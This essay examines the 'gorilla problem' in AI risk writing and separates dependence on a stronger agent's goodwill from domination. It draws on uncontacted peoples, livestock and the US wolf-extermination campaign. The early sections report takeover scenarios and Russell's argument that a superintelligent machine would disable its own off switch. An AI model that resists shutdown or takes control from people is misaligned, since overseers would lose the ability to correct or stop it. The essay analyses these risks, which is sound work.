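# Depending on a more powerful agent's goodwill and being dominated by it: great apes, humans and advanced AI

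## The gorilla comparison and its two readings

The gorilla comparison is an analogy from the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet people decide how much forest gorillas keep, whether poachers go to prison and whether anyone guards the remaining animals. People can decide these things because they are more intelligent. On this analogy, if engineers build machines more intelligent than people, people may one day be in the position gorillas are in now.

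The comparison has probably spread so widely because it is easy to grasp, but it is ambiguous. Humans keep some gorillas alive by choosing to protect them, but they also shoot gorillas and cage them. A writer who warns that humanity could end up like the gorillas might mean that human survival would depend on the machines' choices, or that the machines would rule people, use them or kill them. Writers who draw the comparison often don't say which prediction they are making.

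### Where the comparison comes from

The best-known version of the comparison is by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford University, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that machine intelligence could endanger humanity. Near the start, Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains and owe their "dominant position" to them. He writes that the gorillas' fate "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that humanity's fate would likewise come to depend on what a superintelligent machine did. The comparison also applies to other animals, and the Oxford Martin School (2014) drew it with "many animal species" when announcing the book. Bostrom does see one difference in humanity's favour, which is that humans make the first move and can try to choose what kind of machine appears, whereas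 gorillas had no say in what kind of humans appeared.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats people only at arithmetic. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described one route to a superintelligence, the "intelligence explosion". A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The process might instead run into diminishing returns. The gorilla comparison doesn't depend on which of these would happen, because it concerns what would follow if a superintelligence existed, however fast or slowly it came about.

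The name "gorilla problem" comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Russell thinks gorillas would view this very negatively if they could judge it, since their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines.

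The worry is older than either book. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote an article for *Life*, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He also talked to Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. They discussed a computer that runs a country's economy or its nuclear defences and comes to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. "Once the computers got control," Minsky said, "we might never get it back." People would then survive "at their sufferance", meaning only as long as the computers tolerated them, and with luck the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Minsky also told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. He was wrong about that by decades, but his remark about sufferance doesn't depend on the date.

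### What power over another is

All three men are talking about power. A stronger party has power over a weaker party when it can determine what happens to the weaker party, and the weaker party can neither prevent this nor do the same in return. Power in this sense is an ability, and it exists whether or not anyone uses it. A government that could flood a valley has power over the people who live there even if it never builds the dam.

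Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, an introduction to AI risk for general readers, opens with the question of how humans avoid being overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers. Its answer is that humans have spears, tranquilliser guns and enclosures, band together, and can outwit the animals. These advantages come from intelligence, or from the cooperation and tools it makes possible, much more than from muscle, so none of them looks dependable against something more intelligent than humans.

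Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that the idea of being "smarter than humans" in general makes no sense, because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but this has not helped the chimpanzees. The reply seems right that one party can be stronger without winning every test, if it has enough of an advantage in the abilities that decide who gets their way. It doesn't establish which abilities those are, or that a machine would have them.

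Russell thinks people can't rely on an off switch to keep decisive power over a superintelligent machine. A machine whose sole objective is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so if it is intelligent enough to see this, it has a reason to disable the switch, even without a survival instinct. Minsky had a more mundane reason. Switching off a system that runs a country's whole economy, he told Darrach, "is like cutting off its food supply", and a country that did so would also be at the mercy of any rival that left its own system running. Darrach thought that by 1970 the telephone network, power grid, airlines and food distribution in the United States already relied on computers so heavily that disconnecting the computers would threaten a complete breakdown.

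This last kind of reliance differs from the kind in the gorilla comparison. The danger for a hospital that depends on a generator is that the generator breaks, whereas gorillas depend on humans, who can decide to do something else. Minsky's remark about sufferance concerns computers that can also decide to do something else.

### Dependence or domination

On the first reading, the gorilla comparison is a claim about dependence: whether gorillas live or die depends on what humans choose. The claim is about who holds this power, not how they use it, so it is true of gorillas under careful protection and of gorillas whose protectors are about to lose interest. Bostrom's sentence about the gorillas' fate, Russell's line about the future that humans "deign to allow" and Minsky's "sufferance" are all of this kind.

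Some retellings stay close to Bostrom's version. WUNC (2014), an American public radio station, carried a commentary on his book that sums up the comparison by saying the gorillas' survival depends on "our goodwill", and mentions both the clandestine hunting of gorillas and the efforts to preserve them. This differs slightly from Bostrom's wording, which was that the gorillas' fate depends on humans. Humans might spare an animal out of goodwill, but also because tourists pay to see it or because nobody wants the land.

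The comparison can also be read as a claim about domination, that humans rule gorillas, use them or destroy them, and that machines would do the same to people. This is a claim about conduct, so showing that one side has more power isn't enough to establish it. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, leans this way when it reports his comparison as "one species dominating the planet and the other at the edge of annihilation". Edoardo Campanella (2024), a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, goes further in an essay on the gorilla problem that the Taipei Times reprinted. He writes that bigger brains led humans to "effective world domination" and that the task now is to keep humanity from "being demoted to the status of gorillas".

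Bostrom and Russell share some of the blame with the retellers. Bostrom puts the phrase "dominant position" a few lines before his sentence about the gorillas' fate. Russell, three pages after defining the gorilla problem, grants that superintelligent machines could conceivably "subjugate or eliminate the human race". He returns to the apes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book. One sentence there mentions both the species that survive because "we deign to allow it" and the species that "we have already wiped out". The survivors illustrate dependence, and the extinct species may illustrate domination, but only if humans wiped them out on purpose, which Russell doesn't claim.

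Part of the trouble is probably the word "dominant" itself. A dominant species is the one at the top, with the most influence over how things go. To dominate somebody is to keep them under. Humans could be dominant in the first of these senses and never touch a gorilla, and a reader who slides from rank to treatment will hear a threat in a sentence that only described a ranking. (Some political philosophers use "domination" in yet another way, for the bare possession of unchecked power over someone.)

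Russell's "supremacy and autonomy" can also be separated. Supremacy is a matter of rank, while autonomy means running one's own affairs. On the dependence reading, humans might lose their supremacy to the machines and still govern themselves for as long as the machines let them. If the machines actively dominated people, people would lose both. Campanella worries about a demotion near the beginning of his essay, but he seems to notice this distinction at the end, where he ranks preserving autonomy above preserving supremacy.

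Minsky's image of pets fits both dependence on goodwill and domination. A pet gets food, shelter and often affection from its owner, and would do badly if the owner stopped caring. The owner also decides when it eats, whether it goes outside and whether it breeds. Minsky's "if we're lucky" doesn't show which reading he had in mind. Sparrow, who takes up the image, argues that even the pets of kind owners are unfree.

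### Different harms, different remedies

Someone who reads the comparison as being about dependence should expect harm when the stronger party stops caring, turns to something else, or gives way to a successor with other priorities. Until then the weaker party may do well, and a visitor who looked only at its present condition might find nothing wrong. Domination does harm while it lasts, because the stronger party is deliberately confining, using or killing the weaker one. Evidence that gorillas are dependent would therefore concern what would happen to them if the protection stopped, while evidence that humans dominate them would concern what humans currently do to them and why.

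The remedies also differ, and the difference depends on alignment, the AI researchers' term for getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Russell describes the failure as people, perhaps unintentionally, giving machines objectives that don't match their own. He compares it with the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his family. In one of Russell's modern versions, someone asks a superintelligent machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans but doesn't tell it to preserve the oxygen in the atmosphere. The machine invents a catalyst that quickly restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of that oxygen and everyone suffocates. Russell traces the point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who by 1960 had concluded that people cannot define their own purposes completely and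 correctly.

Suppose researchers solved this problem, and a superintelligence really did want what people want. It would not enslave or exterminate them, because they don't want that, which would settle the worry about active domination. But people would still depend on the machine. They would be safe because it had good objectives, and for as long as it kept them, which is roughly the situation Bostrom's sentence began with. Anyone troubled by that will want to know how stable the objectives are, and whether people could have some protection that doesn't depend on them.

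In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell suggests designing machines that are uncertain about the true objective, and argues that this uncertainty would make them more deferential and easier to control. A machine that might be wrong about what people want has a reason to ask before acting. Campanella summarises the principles behind the version in *Human Compatible*: the machine attaches no value to its own existence, stays unsure of what people prefer, and learns their preferences from their behaviour. Campanella would add outside rules, including a global framework for governing AI that involves both governments and companies.

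The most direct way to prevent both dependence and domination is not to build AI more powerful than we are. Russell doesn't expect this to happen, and concludes that if ending AI research is the only way to solve the gorilla problem, nobody will solve it. He estimates that human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars, which gives companies and governments an enormous incentive to continue. A ban would also be hard to write or enforce, because much of the relevant progress happens on whiteboards and often comes from people working on something else.

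## What it means to depend on another's goodwill

The radio commentary on Bostrom's book described the gorillas' survival as a matter of "our goodwill". Taken literally, this means that gorillas would do worse if people stopped caring about them. If they would do about equally well either way, they don't depend on human goodwill, however much of it there is.

One way to measure a weaker party's dependence on a stronger party's goodwill is to take the weaker party's chance of surviving some period if the goodwill lasts and subtract its chance if the goodwill ends. Goodwill here means concern for the weaker party for its own sake. The difference is near zero if goodwill hardly affects the weaker party's survival, and near one if the weaker party would almost certainly survive with it and die without it.

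### A worked example

Suppose a small people living beside a powerful state has a 0.95 chance of surviving any given decade while the state cares about them, but would have a 0.60 chance if it stopped caring. Their dependence on the state's goodwill is the difference, 0.35.

How safe they are overall also depends on how reliable the goodwill is. Say it holds in a given decade with probability 0.9. Then:

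overall survival = (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.60) = 0.855 + 0.060 = 0.915

Suppose another people lives on a remote island where the main danger is storms, and has a 0.915 chance of surviving each decade whatever its neighbours want. The islanders face the same risk as the valley people, but their dependence on their neighbours' goodwill is zero.

The islanders should build sea walls, while the valley people should watch the state's politics. If a government that doesn't care about them comes to power, their chance of survival drops from 0.95 to 0.60, even though nothing in the valley has changed. Each percentage-point drop in the probability of goodwill lowers their chance of survival by 0.35 of a percentage point. They can make themselves safer by making the goodwill last or by finding protection that doesn't depend on it.

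The two peoples' chances of survival can also differ over longer periods. If the state decides afresh every decade, both have about a 0.64 chance of lasting fifty years. If goodwill never returns once lost, the islanders' chance is still 0.64, but the valley people's falls to about 0.55, because a single loss of goodwill leaves them at greater risk from then on.

The subtraction only works if nothing else changes along with the goodwill. If a state stopped caring about its neighbours during a famine, the famine would cause some of the deaths that followed. The 0.60 also applies only if the state merely stops caring. If it came to hate the valley people, their chances would presumably be worse.

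### Other reasons to leave someone alone

A stronger party can spare a weaker one without caring about it. The state might make money from the valley people's coffee (self-interest), fear a penalty for attacking them (deterrence), or want nothing in the valley (indifference). Any of these could keep the valley people alive without the state's goodwill, so the 0.60 includes all three. If the valley people found an ally who would reliably defend them, that figure might rise to 0.90. Their dependence would then be only 0.05, even though the state was as strong and as kind as before.

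The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, rely partly on deterrence. According to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a global survey by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, outsiders have been trying to contact the Sentinelese for at least 140 years. The Sentinelese warn visitors off and then attack. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who came back after they had shot arrows at him. But arrows would deter the Indian armed forces much less than they deter missionaries and fishermen, so the Sentinelese need the Indian state to have some other reason for staying away.

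These protections can fail too. Coffee prices can fall, allies can lose interest, and indifference ends when somebody finds a use for the land. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 of the Hongana Manyawa people live without outside contact in a forest that has nickel beneath it. Survival International reports that the mining companies had known for at least a dozen years that these people were there, but ignored or denied it.

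It's often hard to tell an agent's motive from its behaviour. A caring neighbour, a frightened neighbour and a neighbour with no interest in the valley may all stay out of it. They behave differently only when something changes, such as the price of nickel.

### Being left alone and being helped

The weaker party may need forbearance, meaning that the stronger party refrains from harming it, or support, meaning that the stronger party actively helps it. A gorilla in a forest that nobody visits needs people to keep staying away, but one in a forest full of snares may need people to come every day to remove them.

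One way to tell these needs apart is to imagine that the stronger party vanished. A man held at gunpoint by a robber would be safe, while an infant with nobody but its parents to care for it would die within days. By the subtraction, the two could score about the same, since the man might die if the robber stopped showing mercy and the infant would die if its parents stopped caring. The political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, in *Domination as Disempowering Power*, insists that an acceptable theory of social power must distinguish parents, doctors and teachers from robbers. The size of the dependence can't do that. The vanishing test does better, but it fails for a kidnapper who keeps someone in a locked cellar and brings food. The captive would starve if the kidnapper vanished, but only needs the kidnapper's support because the kidnapper locked them up.

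Forbearance and support also fail in different ways. Forbearance fails only if the stronger party does something, even by accident, while support fails as soon as the stronger party gets bored, runs out of money or forgets. A loss of interest might therefore be fatal to a people who need support but harmless to a people who need only forbearance, as long as nobody wants their land.

### The cost of leaving

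Political philosophers often approach dependence by considering how hard it would be for the weaker party to leave the relationship. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Power is arbitrary, roughly, when nothing reliably constrains how its holder uses it.

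*On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Gwilym David Blunt, 2015) draws on Lovett to set out four conditions for domination. The parties must be in a social relationship, meaning that what one does depends partly on what the other does. One party must have more power, the weaker party must be dependent, and the stronger party's power must be arbitrary. Dependency here means that leaving would bring unreasonable losses, even if it is possible. A miner in a town with one employer is free to resign, but she may lose her house and her friends if she does.

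Depending on someone's goodwill often goes together with finding it hard to leave them, but not always. If the miner had a contract that the courts enforced, resigning would still ruin her, but it would hardly matter whether her employer liked her. A hitchhiker can easily get out at the next traffic light, but she still depends on the driver's goodwill between stops. Being able to leave protects someone only if they have enough warning to do it, and she can't get out if the driver turns on her at seventy miles an hour.

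The political theorist Pamela Pansardi raises a different problem, that exit costs and power may not be separate conditions. If a master credibly threatens to kill a slave for trying to escape, her exit cost is high because of the master's power. Pansardi prefers to define domination simply as an extreme inequality of power.

The objection seems mostly right. Blunt writes that the inequality of power must be large enough to produce dependency, which already makes one condition a result of the other. Cases without threats also support the objection. If a second doctor opens a practice in a village, patients can leave the first more easily, so the first has less power over them. Still, how hard it is to leave is worth tracking, even if it is only one aspect of power, because it suggests a remedy. Bringing in another doctor is enough, without weakening or reforming the first.

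### The power to withhold help

Most philosophers who write about domination focus on interference, such as coercion, threats and deception. But a doctor's power is largely the power to give or refuse help as the doctor pleases, which Tom O'Shea calls "assistive arbitrary power" in *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*.

O'Shea first shows that some refusals already count as interference. A pharmacist who for no good reason won't sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the customer, and so does a company that has a monopoly on a drug and charges an extortionate price for it. But many refusals only fail to provide a benefit. Hospital staff may refuse to move a patient to the front of the queue for physical rehabilitation, or to offer a few more sessions of psychotherapy. Relatives may refuse to drive a patient who can't drive. It would be odd to say that they had interfered with anyone.

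The power to make someone better off could make them less free. O'Shea finds this more plausible when one person can decide whether to meet another's basic needs, leaving would be hard and there are few alternatives. Illness tends to produce these conditions, because a sick person is less able to look after herself, cope with ending a relationship and find somebody new. She then has a reason to agree with whoever is helping her and to avoid annoying them, even if they never threaten to stop. O'Shea leaves open whether this is domination in the full sense, and claims only that it brings similar problems.

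This doesn't make needing other people a misfortune in itself. O'Shea quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre on the "virtues of acknowledged dependence", which include being able to accept help without undue reluctance, and agrees that fantasies of self-sufficiency do harm. The problem O'Shea describes arises only when the helper's power is also arbitrary.

### An infant and a patient

An infant mostly needs support, because it can't feed itself or keep itself warm. It also needs forbearance, since anyone strong enough to carry it is strong enough to hurt it. (Whether this makes even loving parents dominators is a separate dispute.) But a baby in a town may have grandparents, neighbours and a child protection service who could take over if its parents stopped caring. The law also gives uncaring parents a selfish reason to behave. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*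 (2018) notes, penalties make abuse risky for the abuser, though not impossible.

If the same baby and parents were in a cabin cut off by snow, the baby would depend almost completely on its parents' goodwill. The baby in the town is just as helpless, and it would also die if every adult stopped caring. But it depends heavily on adults in general and only slightly on its parents. A claim about dependence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose goodwill is needed.

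A patient with a chronic illness whose town has one doctor also needs support, and she would find it hard to leave because the next clinic is several hours away. Yet she may not depend much on the doctor's goodwill. O'Shea points out that formal healthcare seldom depends on the uncontrolled will of the staff, since procedures and professional judgement decide most of what a patient gets. A doctor who strongly dislikes her may still treat her properly. She depends on the doctor's work, which is secured by a salary, a set of rules and the possibility of a complaint. If the rules are lax and nobody reviews the doctor's decisions, the doctor's feelings about her start to matter again.

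Her brother, who drives her to the clinic, is under no such rules. O'Shea thinks it would be neither feasible nor desirable to make relatives account for how much they help. He suggests making sure that other support is available if the relationship breaks down. A hospital minibus would reduce the patient's dependence on her brother, even if she never rode in it, because it would raise her chances of reaching the clinic if he stopped caring.

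### Peoples who avoid contact

Uncontacted peoples are Indigenous groups who know that outsiders exist and avoid them. Survival International counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Funai, Brazil's federal Indigenous affairs agency, had 115 records of isolated peoples in early December 2026, of which it had confirmed 29 and was still studying 86 (Oliveira, 2026, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*).

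The idea of an exit cost does not fit these peoples well, because many of them have already left. The ancestors of some fled from rubber barons who enslaved and killed Amazonian peoples around 1900. They now have nowhere further to go, and outsiders keep getting closer.

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials sought out isolated peoples to "pacify" and integrate them. An anthropologist at Survival International, quoted in Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*, says half of a people commonly died in the first year of contact, mostly because they had no immunity to ordinary infections. The expeditions brought doctors and medicine, but this made no difference. Brazil stopped seeking contact in 1987, but in 2015 two American anthropologists argued in the journal *Science* that all isolated peoples should have contact with the outside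 world.

In this case well-meant support killed people, and Funai, as Oliveira reports, runs no aid projects for isolated peoples. But they need more than the state's forbearance, because the state isn't the only stronger party. Survival International finds that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of uncontacted groups worldwide, and mining more than 40 per cent. Many loggers and miners won't stay out unless someone keeps them out. Funai watches the forest by satellite, restricts access to it, sets up health checkpoints and takes part in enforcement operations. This is support, even though isolated peoples may never see the people who provide it. If the Brazilian state vanished, as in the test above, isolated peoples would be free of one danger but exposed to several others.

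When forbearance fails, people who needed only to be left alone may come to need support as well. *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (2026), in the newspaper Estado de Minas, describes three Awá people, two sisters and the son of one of them, who lived by hunting and gathering in the state of Maranhão until loggers closed in on them. They caught influenza and tuberculosis in the forest and became too weak to hunt, and they had nobody else to hunt for them. They took refuge in a settled Awá community because the loggers, like the kidnapper, had left them needing support they had not needed before.

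Something similar may be happening now. On November 16, 2026, around 20 isolated Awá approached a government post in another part of Maranhão and apparently asked for yams, ABC News reported in *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). They went back into the forest. Neighbours thought the children and old people looked very thin, but nobody has diagnosed malnutrition or established that a shortage of food drove them out, according to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*.

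One contested forecast and one growing population suggest that uncontacted peoples depend heavily on protection, but they aren't enough to put a number on that dependence. Survival International, a campaigning organisation, says that almost half of the world's uncontacted groups could be wiped out within ten years if present threats continue. Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse that estimate (*Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025). In 1998, Brazil fully recognised the territory of an isolated people whom outsiders call the Massaco, after a nearby river. Funai estimates that their population has doubled since the 1990s, to more than 250 (ExplorersWeb, *Photos Reveal Uncontacted Amazon People*).

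The Guajajara, who share the territory with the isolated Awá, also help protect them. They have organised forest guardians who patrol the territory and confront intruders. Sarah Shenker of Survival International told ABC News that this work has led to killings in the Guajajara community, and that the government is ultimately responsible for the territory. The guardians probably reduce the Awá's dependence on the state, but it's hard to believe they could replace it.

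Brazilian law also requires the state to protect Indigenous land, so in principle the protection shouldn't depend on officials' goodwill, but in practice it partly does. Survival International reports that under President Jair Bolsonaro, who left office at the start of 2023, officials conspired to suppress evidence of an uncontacted people in the Ituna Itatá territory so that ranchers could move in. Legal protection for that people relied on officials being willing to admit that they existed.

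## Control, exploitation, elimination and neglect

The ranchers who sought Ituna Itatá wanted only the land and had no use for the people living there. The rubber barons of around 1900 needed people, whom they enslaved to collect rubber. Ranchers and rubber barons can both destroy a people, but only the rubber barons lose something they need, their workforce, when nobody is left.

A stronger party actively dominates a weaker one when it deliberately controls, exploits or eliminates it. It neglects the weaker party when the harm it causes is only a side effect of pursuing something else.

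### What the stronger party wants

Control means directing what the weaker party does. This doesn't require giving orders. A farmer seldom tells a cow where to go, because a fence does the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes dominating power as power over other agents or over the conditions in which they act. (Many republican philosophers think that merely having such power is domination, but control in the present sense is something the stronger party actually does.)

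A controller wants compliance, but may want it for almost any reason. A prison governor directs prisoners but wouldn't mind having none if crime stopped. A parent directs a toddler mostly for the toddler's benefit. Control alone therefore doesn't show whether the controller cares about the other party, uses it or would rather be rid of it.

Exploitation means taking a benefit from the weaker party on terms it cannot refuse. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright uses a stricter definition in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents* (2000), with three conditions: the exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off, this happens because the exploited have no access to some productive resource such as land, and the exploiters take what the exploited produce by their labour. If only the last condition is missing, Wright calls the relation "nonexploitative economic oppression". A definition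 that covers animals can't require labour, since a pig's meat isn't work the pig has done, but Wright's labour condition does show that exploiters need the people they exploit.

Wright's opponent in the paper, the sociologist Aage Sørensen, doubted that it mattered whether European settlers took Native Americans' labour, since the settlers gained at their expense and the two sides fought either way. Wright answers by comparing North America with South Africa. Settlers took the land in both places, but in South Africa they also put the indigenous population to work, first on farms and later in mines. In North America they mostly didn't. A slave owner who killed all his slaves would ruin himself, but the North American settlers had no need of the people whose land they were taking, so they could resort to genocide.

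Elimination means destroying the weaker party on purpose. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished between harming people to benefit from their presence and harming them to remove an obstacle they present. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, illustrates the second kind with a person fleeing a murderer over a narrow, wobbly bridge where a hiker is standing. Shaking the bridge to tip the hiker off would be elimination. If the runner just runs, knowing that the hiker will probably fall, the death is a side effect. The runner could also exploit the hiker by grabbing her as a shield.

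Imagining that the weaker party had never existed helps to distinguish exploitation, elimination and neglect, just as imagining that the stronger party vanished helped to distinguish forbearance from support. Without the hiker, a runner who wanted to use her as a shield (exploitation) would be worse off, one who meant to shake her off (elimination) would be spared the effort, and one who meant to run regardless (neglect) would act the same way.

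### Harm without an aim

Neglect can kill as surely as elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares two bomber pilots who are certain to kill the same number of civilians. One wants to kill them to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other is aiming at a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die, but has no aim concerning them and would be content if they were all away that day.

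"Neglect" is a slightly odd word for what the second pilot does, because it suggests forgetting, and the pilot did not forget anything. The word has to cover both harm that the stronger party never noticed and harm that it foresaw and caused anyway.

The Xerces blue was a butterfly that lived only on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco. The city spread over the dunes, and the butterfly died out in the early 1940s. The people who built the houses wanted somewhere to live, and most of them had probably never heard of it. The mining companies on Halmahera, by contrast, had known about the Hongana Manyawa for years, but they still wanted only the nickel.

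The line between neglect and elimination can be hard to draw. If a company clears a forest knowing that a species lives nowhere else, the defence that it meant to remove the trees but not the species sounds like an evasion. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have no agreed solution. For the defence to hold, it must at least be true that the company would have cleared the forest if the species had never lived there. If so, the extinction was not part of its purpose, though the company may be just as much to blame.

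People are also more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, according to psychological research by Joshua Knobe that the same encyclopedia article describes. Anger at an extinction is therefore weak evidence that somebody intended it.

This matters for sweeping claims about humans and other animals. *Listening to the Nonhuman World* (Blake, 2025) quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum: "No non-human animal escapes human domination." She may well be right if she means that humans have power over every animal. But Blake names both greed and indifference as reasons humans treat nature badly, and indifference usually leads to neglect. The Xerces blue butterfly was neglected in this way by the builders of San Francisco, who didn't rule it, use it or set out to destroy it.

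### Livestock and pets

People both control and exploit livestock. A farmer decides where a pig lives, what it eats, whether it breeds and when it dies, and then sells the meat. Farmers need pigs, so they keep many of them. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science estimate that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes in total, 30 times as much as all wild land mammals.

The gap is fairly new. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s all wild mammals, on land and at sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. According to Weizmann USA's *Protecting Our Planet*, the wild total has since fallen by about 70 per cent, while the weight of domesticated mammals has risen by about 400 per cent.

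If numbers were all that mattered, being useful to humans would look like a piece of luck. But the numbers reflect how much people want meat and milk, and they are no guide to how the animals live. A farmer needs a herd of cattle for as long as the farm lasts, but needs a particular steer only until it is heavy enough to slaughter. Whether an exploiter needs the weaker party alive can thus have one answer for the group and another for each member. (A hunter who shoots an ape for its meat needs the rest of the apes only if he plans to come back.)

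Wright argues that being needed gives the exploited some power. Workers always keep some control over how hard they work, so exploiters have to pay for supervision and punishment, which the exploited can make more expensive. Cattle have very little of this power. They can kick but can't organise a strike, and farmers have bred them for docility for thousands of years. Being needed protects cattle from extinction but does almost nothing to prevent their slaughter.

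An owner may control a dog as thoroughly as a farmer controls a cow, but most owners also want the dog to do well for its own sake. On a literal reading of the definition, they still exploit it, because they get company that the dog never agreed to provide. That seems wrong for a dog with a long and comfortable life. Wright's first condition gives a reason to exclude this case, because it requires the exploiter to gain through the other party's loss, and a contented dog loses little by being company. Pugs are a harder case, because breeders select them for the flat faces that buyers like, and those faces leave many of the dogs struggling to breathe. Keeping a pet always involves control, then, but it involves exploitation only when the owner gains through the animal's loss.

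### The campaign against wolves

In 1915 the United States government began sending hunters to kill the predators that ate livestock on western ranges. They and the state employees working with them killed 3,630 wolves with traps and guns in six years, according to the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Government Hunters Kill Many Predatory Animals* (1921). That figure excludes the animals they poisoned, many of which nobody found. The department estimated that each wolf destroyed about $1,000 worth of livestock.

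Hunters also killed at least 136 wolves inside Yellowstone National Park between 1914 and 1926, including 80 pups. The National Wildlife Federation quotes the park's annual report for 1916, which records the hiring of two special rangers "for the purpose of exterminating carnivorous animals".

Montana paid private hunters a bounty for each wolf pelt. Nesslage, Wilberg and Riley analysed 33,121 of these bounties from 1902 to 1920 in *Rates and Spatial Patterns of Decline in Historical Cougar and Wolf Populations*. The state raised the bounty for an adult wolf from $5 to $10 in 1906 and to $15 in 1912, but the number of payments fell by 15 per cent a year up to 1910 and by 33 per cent a year after that. Payments dropped from more than 4,000 a year in the early 1900s to none by 1928. This suggests that hunters were running out of wolves, though settlers were also destroying the wolves' prey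 and habitat.

Montana paid bounties on cougars too, but the cougars survived, largely because of terrain and hardly at all because of anyone's goodwill. Nesslage and colleagues explain that the remaining cougars lived in rugged mountains far from most people, whereas wolves did best on the open prairie, where people wanted to farm.

The U.S. Department of Agriculture (1922) reported that sales of predator skins had brought the treasury $283,000. But government hunters had also put out more than 1.2 million poisoned baits in the previous year, a poor way to collect skins because many poisoned animals are never found. The department measured success by the cattle and game saved, which it valued at more than $4 million for the year, and it would have preferred that there were no wolves at all.

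Bounty hunters, by contrast, earned $15 for each wolf they killed, so they would lose that income if wolves were eliminated from Montana. Some tried to make up for the shortage of wolves by handing in coyote pelts as wolf pelts. As with dependence on goodwill, a claim about elimination has to specify whose aim it describes.

The campaign also shows that an exploiter may protect the animals it exploits. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) announced that a "relentless war against predators" had killed 1,365 wolves and 102,979 coyotes in a year. It said this had sent tens of thousands of lambs, calves and turkeys to market "instead of into the maws" of coyotes and bobcats. People protected the farm animals because they intended to eat them, but someone who saw only the protection might have mistaken it for goodwill.

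### What would prevent the harm

An egg farmer knows a lot about hens. Telling him more won't get them out of their cages unless he also gives something up, such as some income. He may do it because a law requires it, because customers will pay more for the eggs, or because he comes to feel sorry for the hens. But the hens' gain is likely to be his loss, so he has an ongoing reason to resist.

The builders of San Francisco had no such stake in the extinction of the Xerces blue butterfly. If they had noticed it in time and cared about it, they might have left a few dunes alone and built the houses elsewhere. Preventing neglect sometimes takes only a small change like that. On Halmahera it would be much more expensive, because the companies would have to care enough to give up the nickel, or face a penalty large enough to make them. Still, they would presumably accept a way to get the nickel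 without harming the Hongana Manyawa.

A rancher who wants wolves gone can't accept a plan that leaves them where they are unless something removes his reason. Guard dogs or compensation for dead calves might do that. If nothing does, someone has to stop him from getting rid of the wolves.

Being noticed by the stronger party therefore helps the weaker one only if the stronger party also comes to care about it or has some other reason to hold back. The government's hunters paid very close attention to wolves, and the Department of Agriculture wanted men with years of experience with them. A people that outsiders have overlooked may be worse off once the outsiders discover that these people are in their way or could be used as cheap labour.

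Control raises another difficulty, because the controller may already care about the person he controls. If a father runs his adult daughter's life out of love, persuading him to love her more won't make him stop. He has to let her make her own decisions, including some he thinks are bad for her.

### How the relations combine and change

Settlers in the United States first harmed wolves through neglect, without any aim concerning them. Farming spread west in the 1800s and wiped out much of the wolves' prey, so the wolves turned to livestock, according to the National Park Service's *History of Wolf Management*. This gave settlers a reason to want the wolves dead. By the 1960s, the only wolves left in the United States outside Alaska were in the forests of northern Minnesota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Gray Wolf Under the Endangered Species Act (ESA)*.

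The government that had paid for the poison then reversed its policy. In 1995 and 1996 biologists brought 31 wolves from Canada to Yellowstone, fitted them with radio collars, kept them in pens and fed them carcasses twice a week, while rangers stood guard. The government was now both controlling and supporting the wolves. By the end of 2022 seven western states had an estimated 2,797 wolves, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Finding for the Gray Wolf* (2024), even though some of those states allow wolf hunting.

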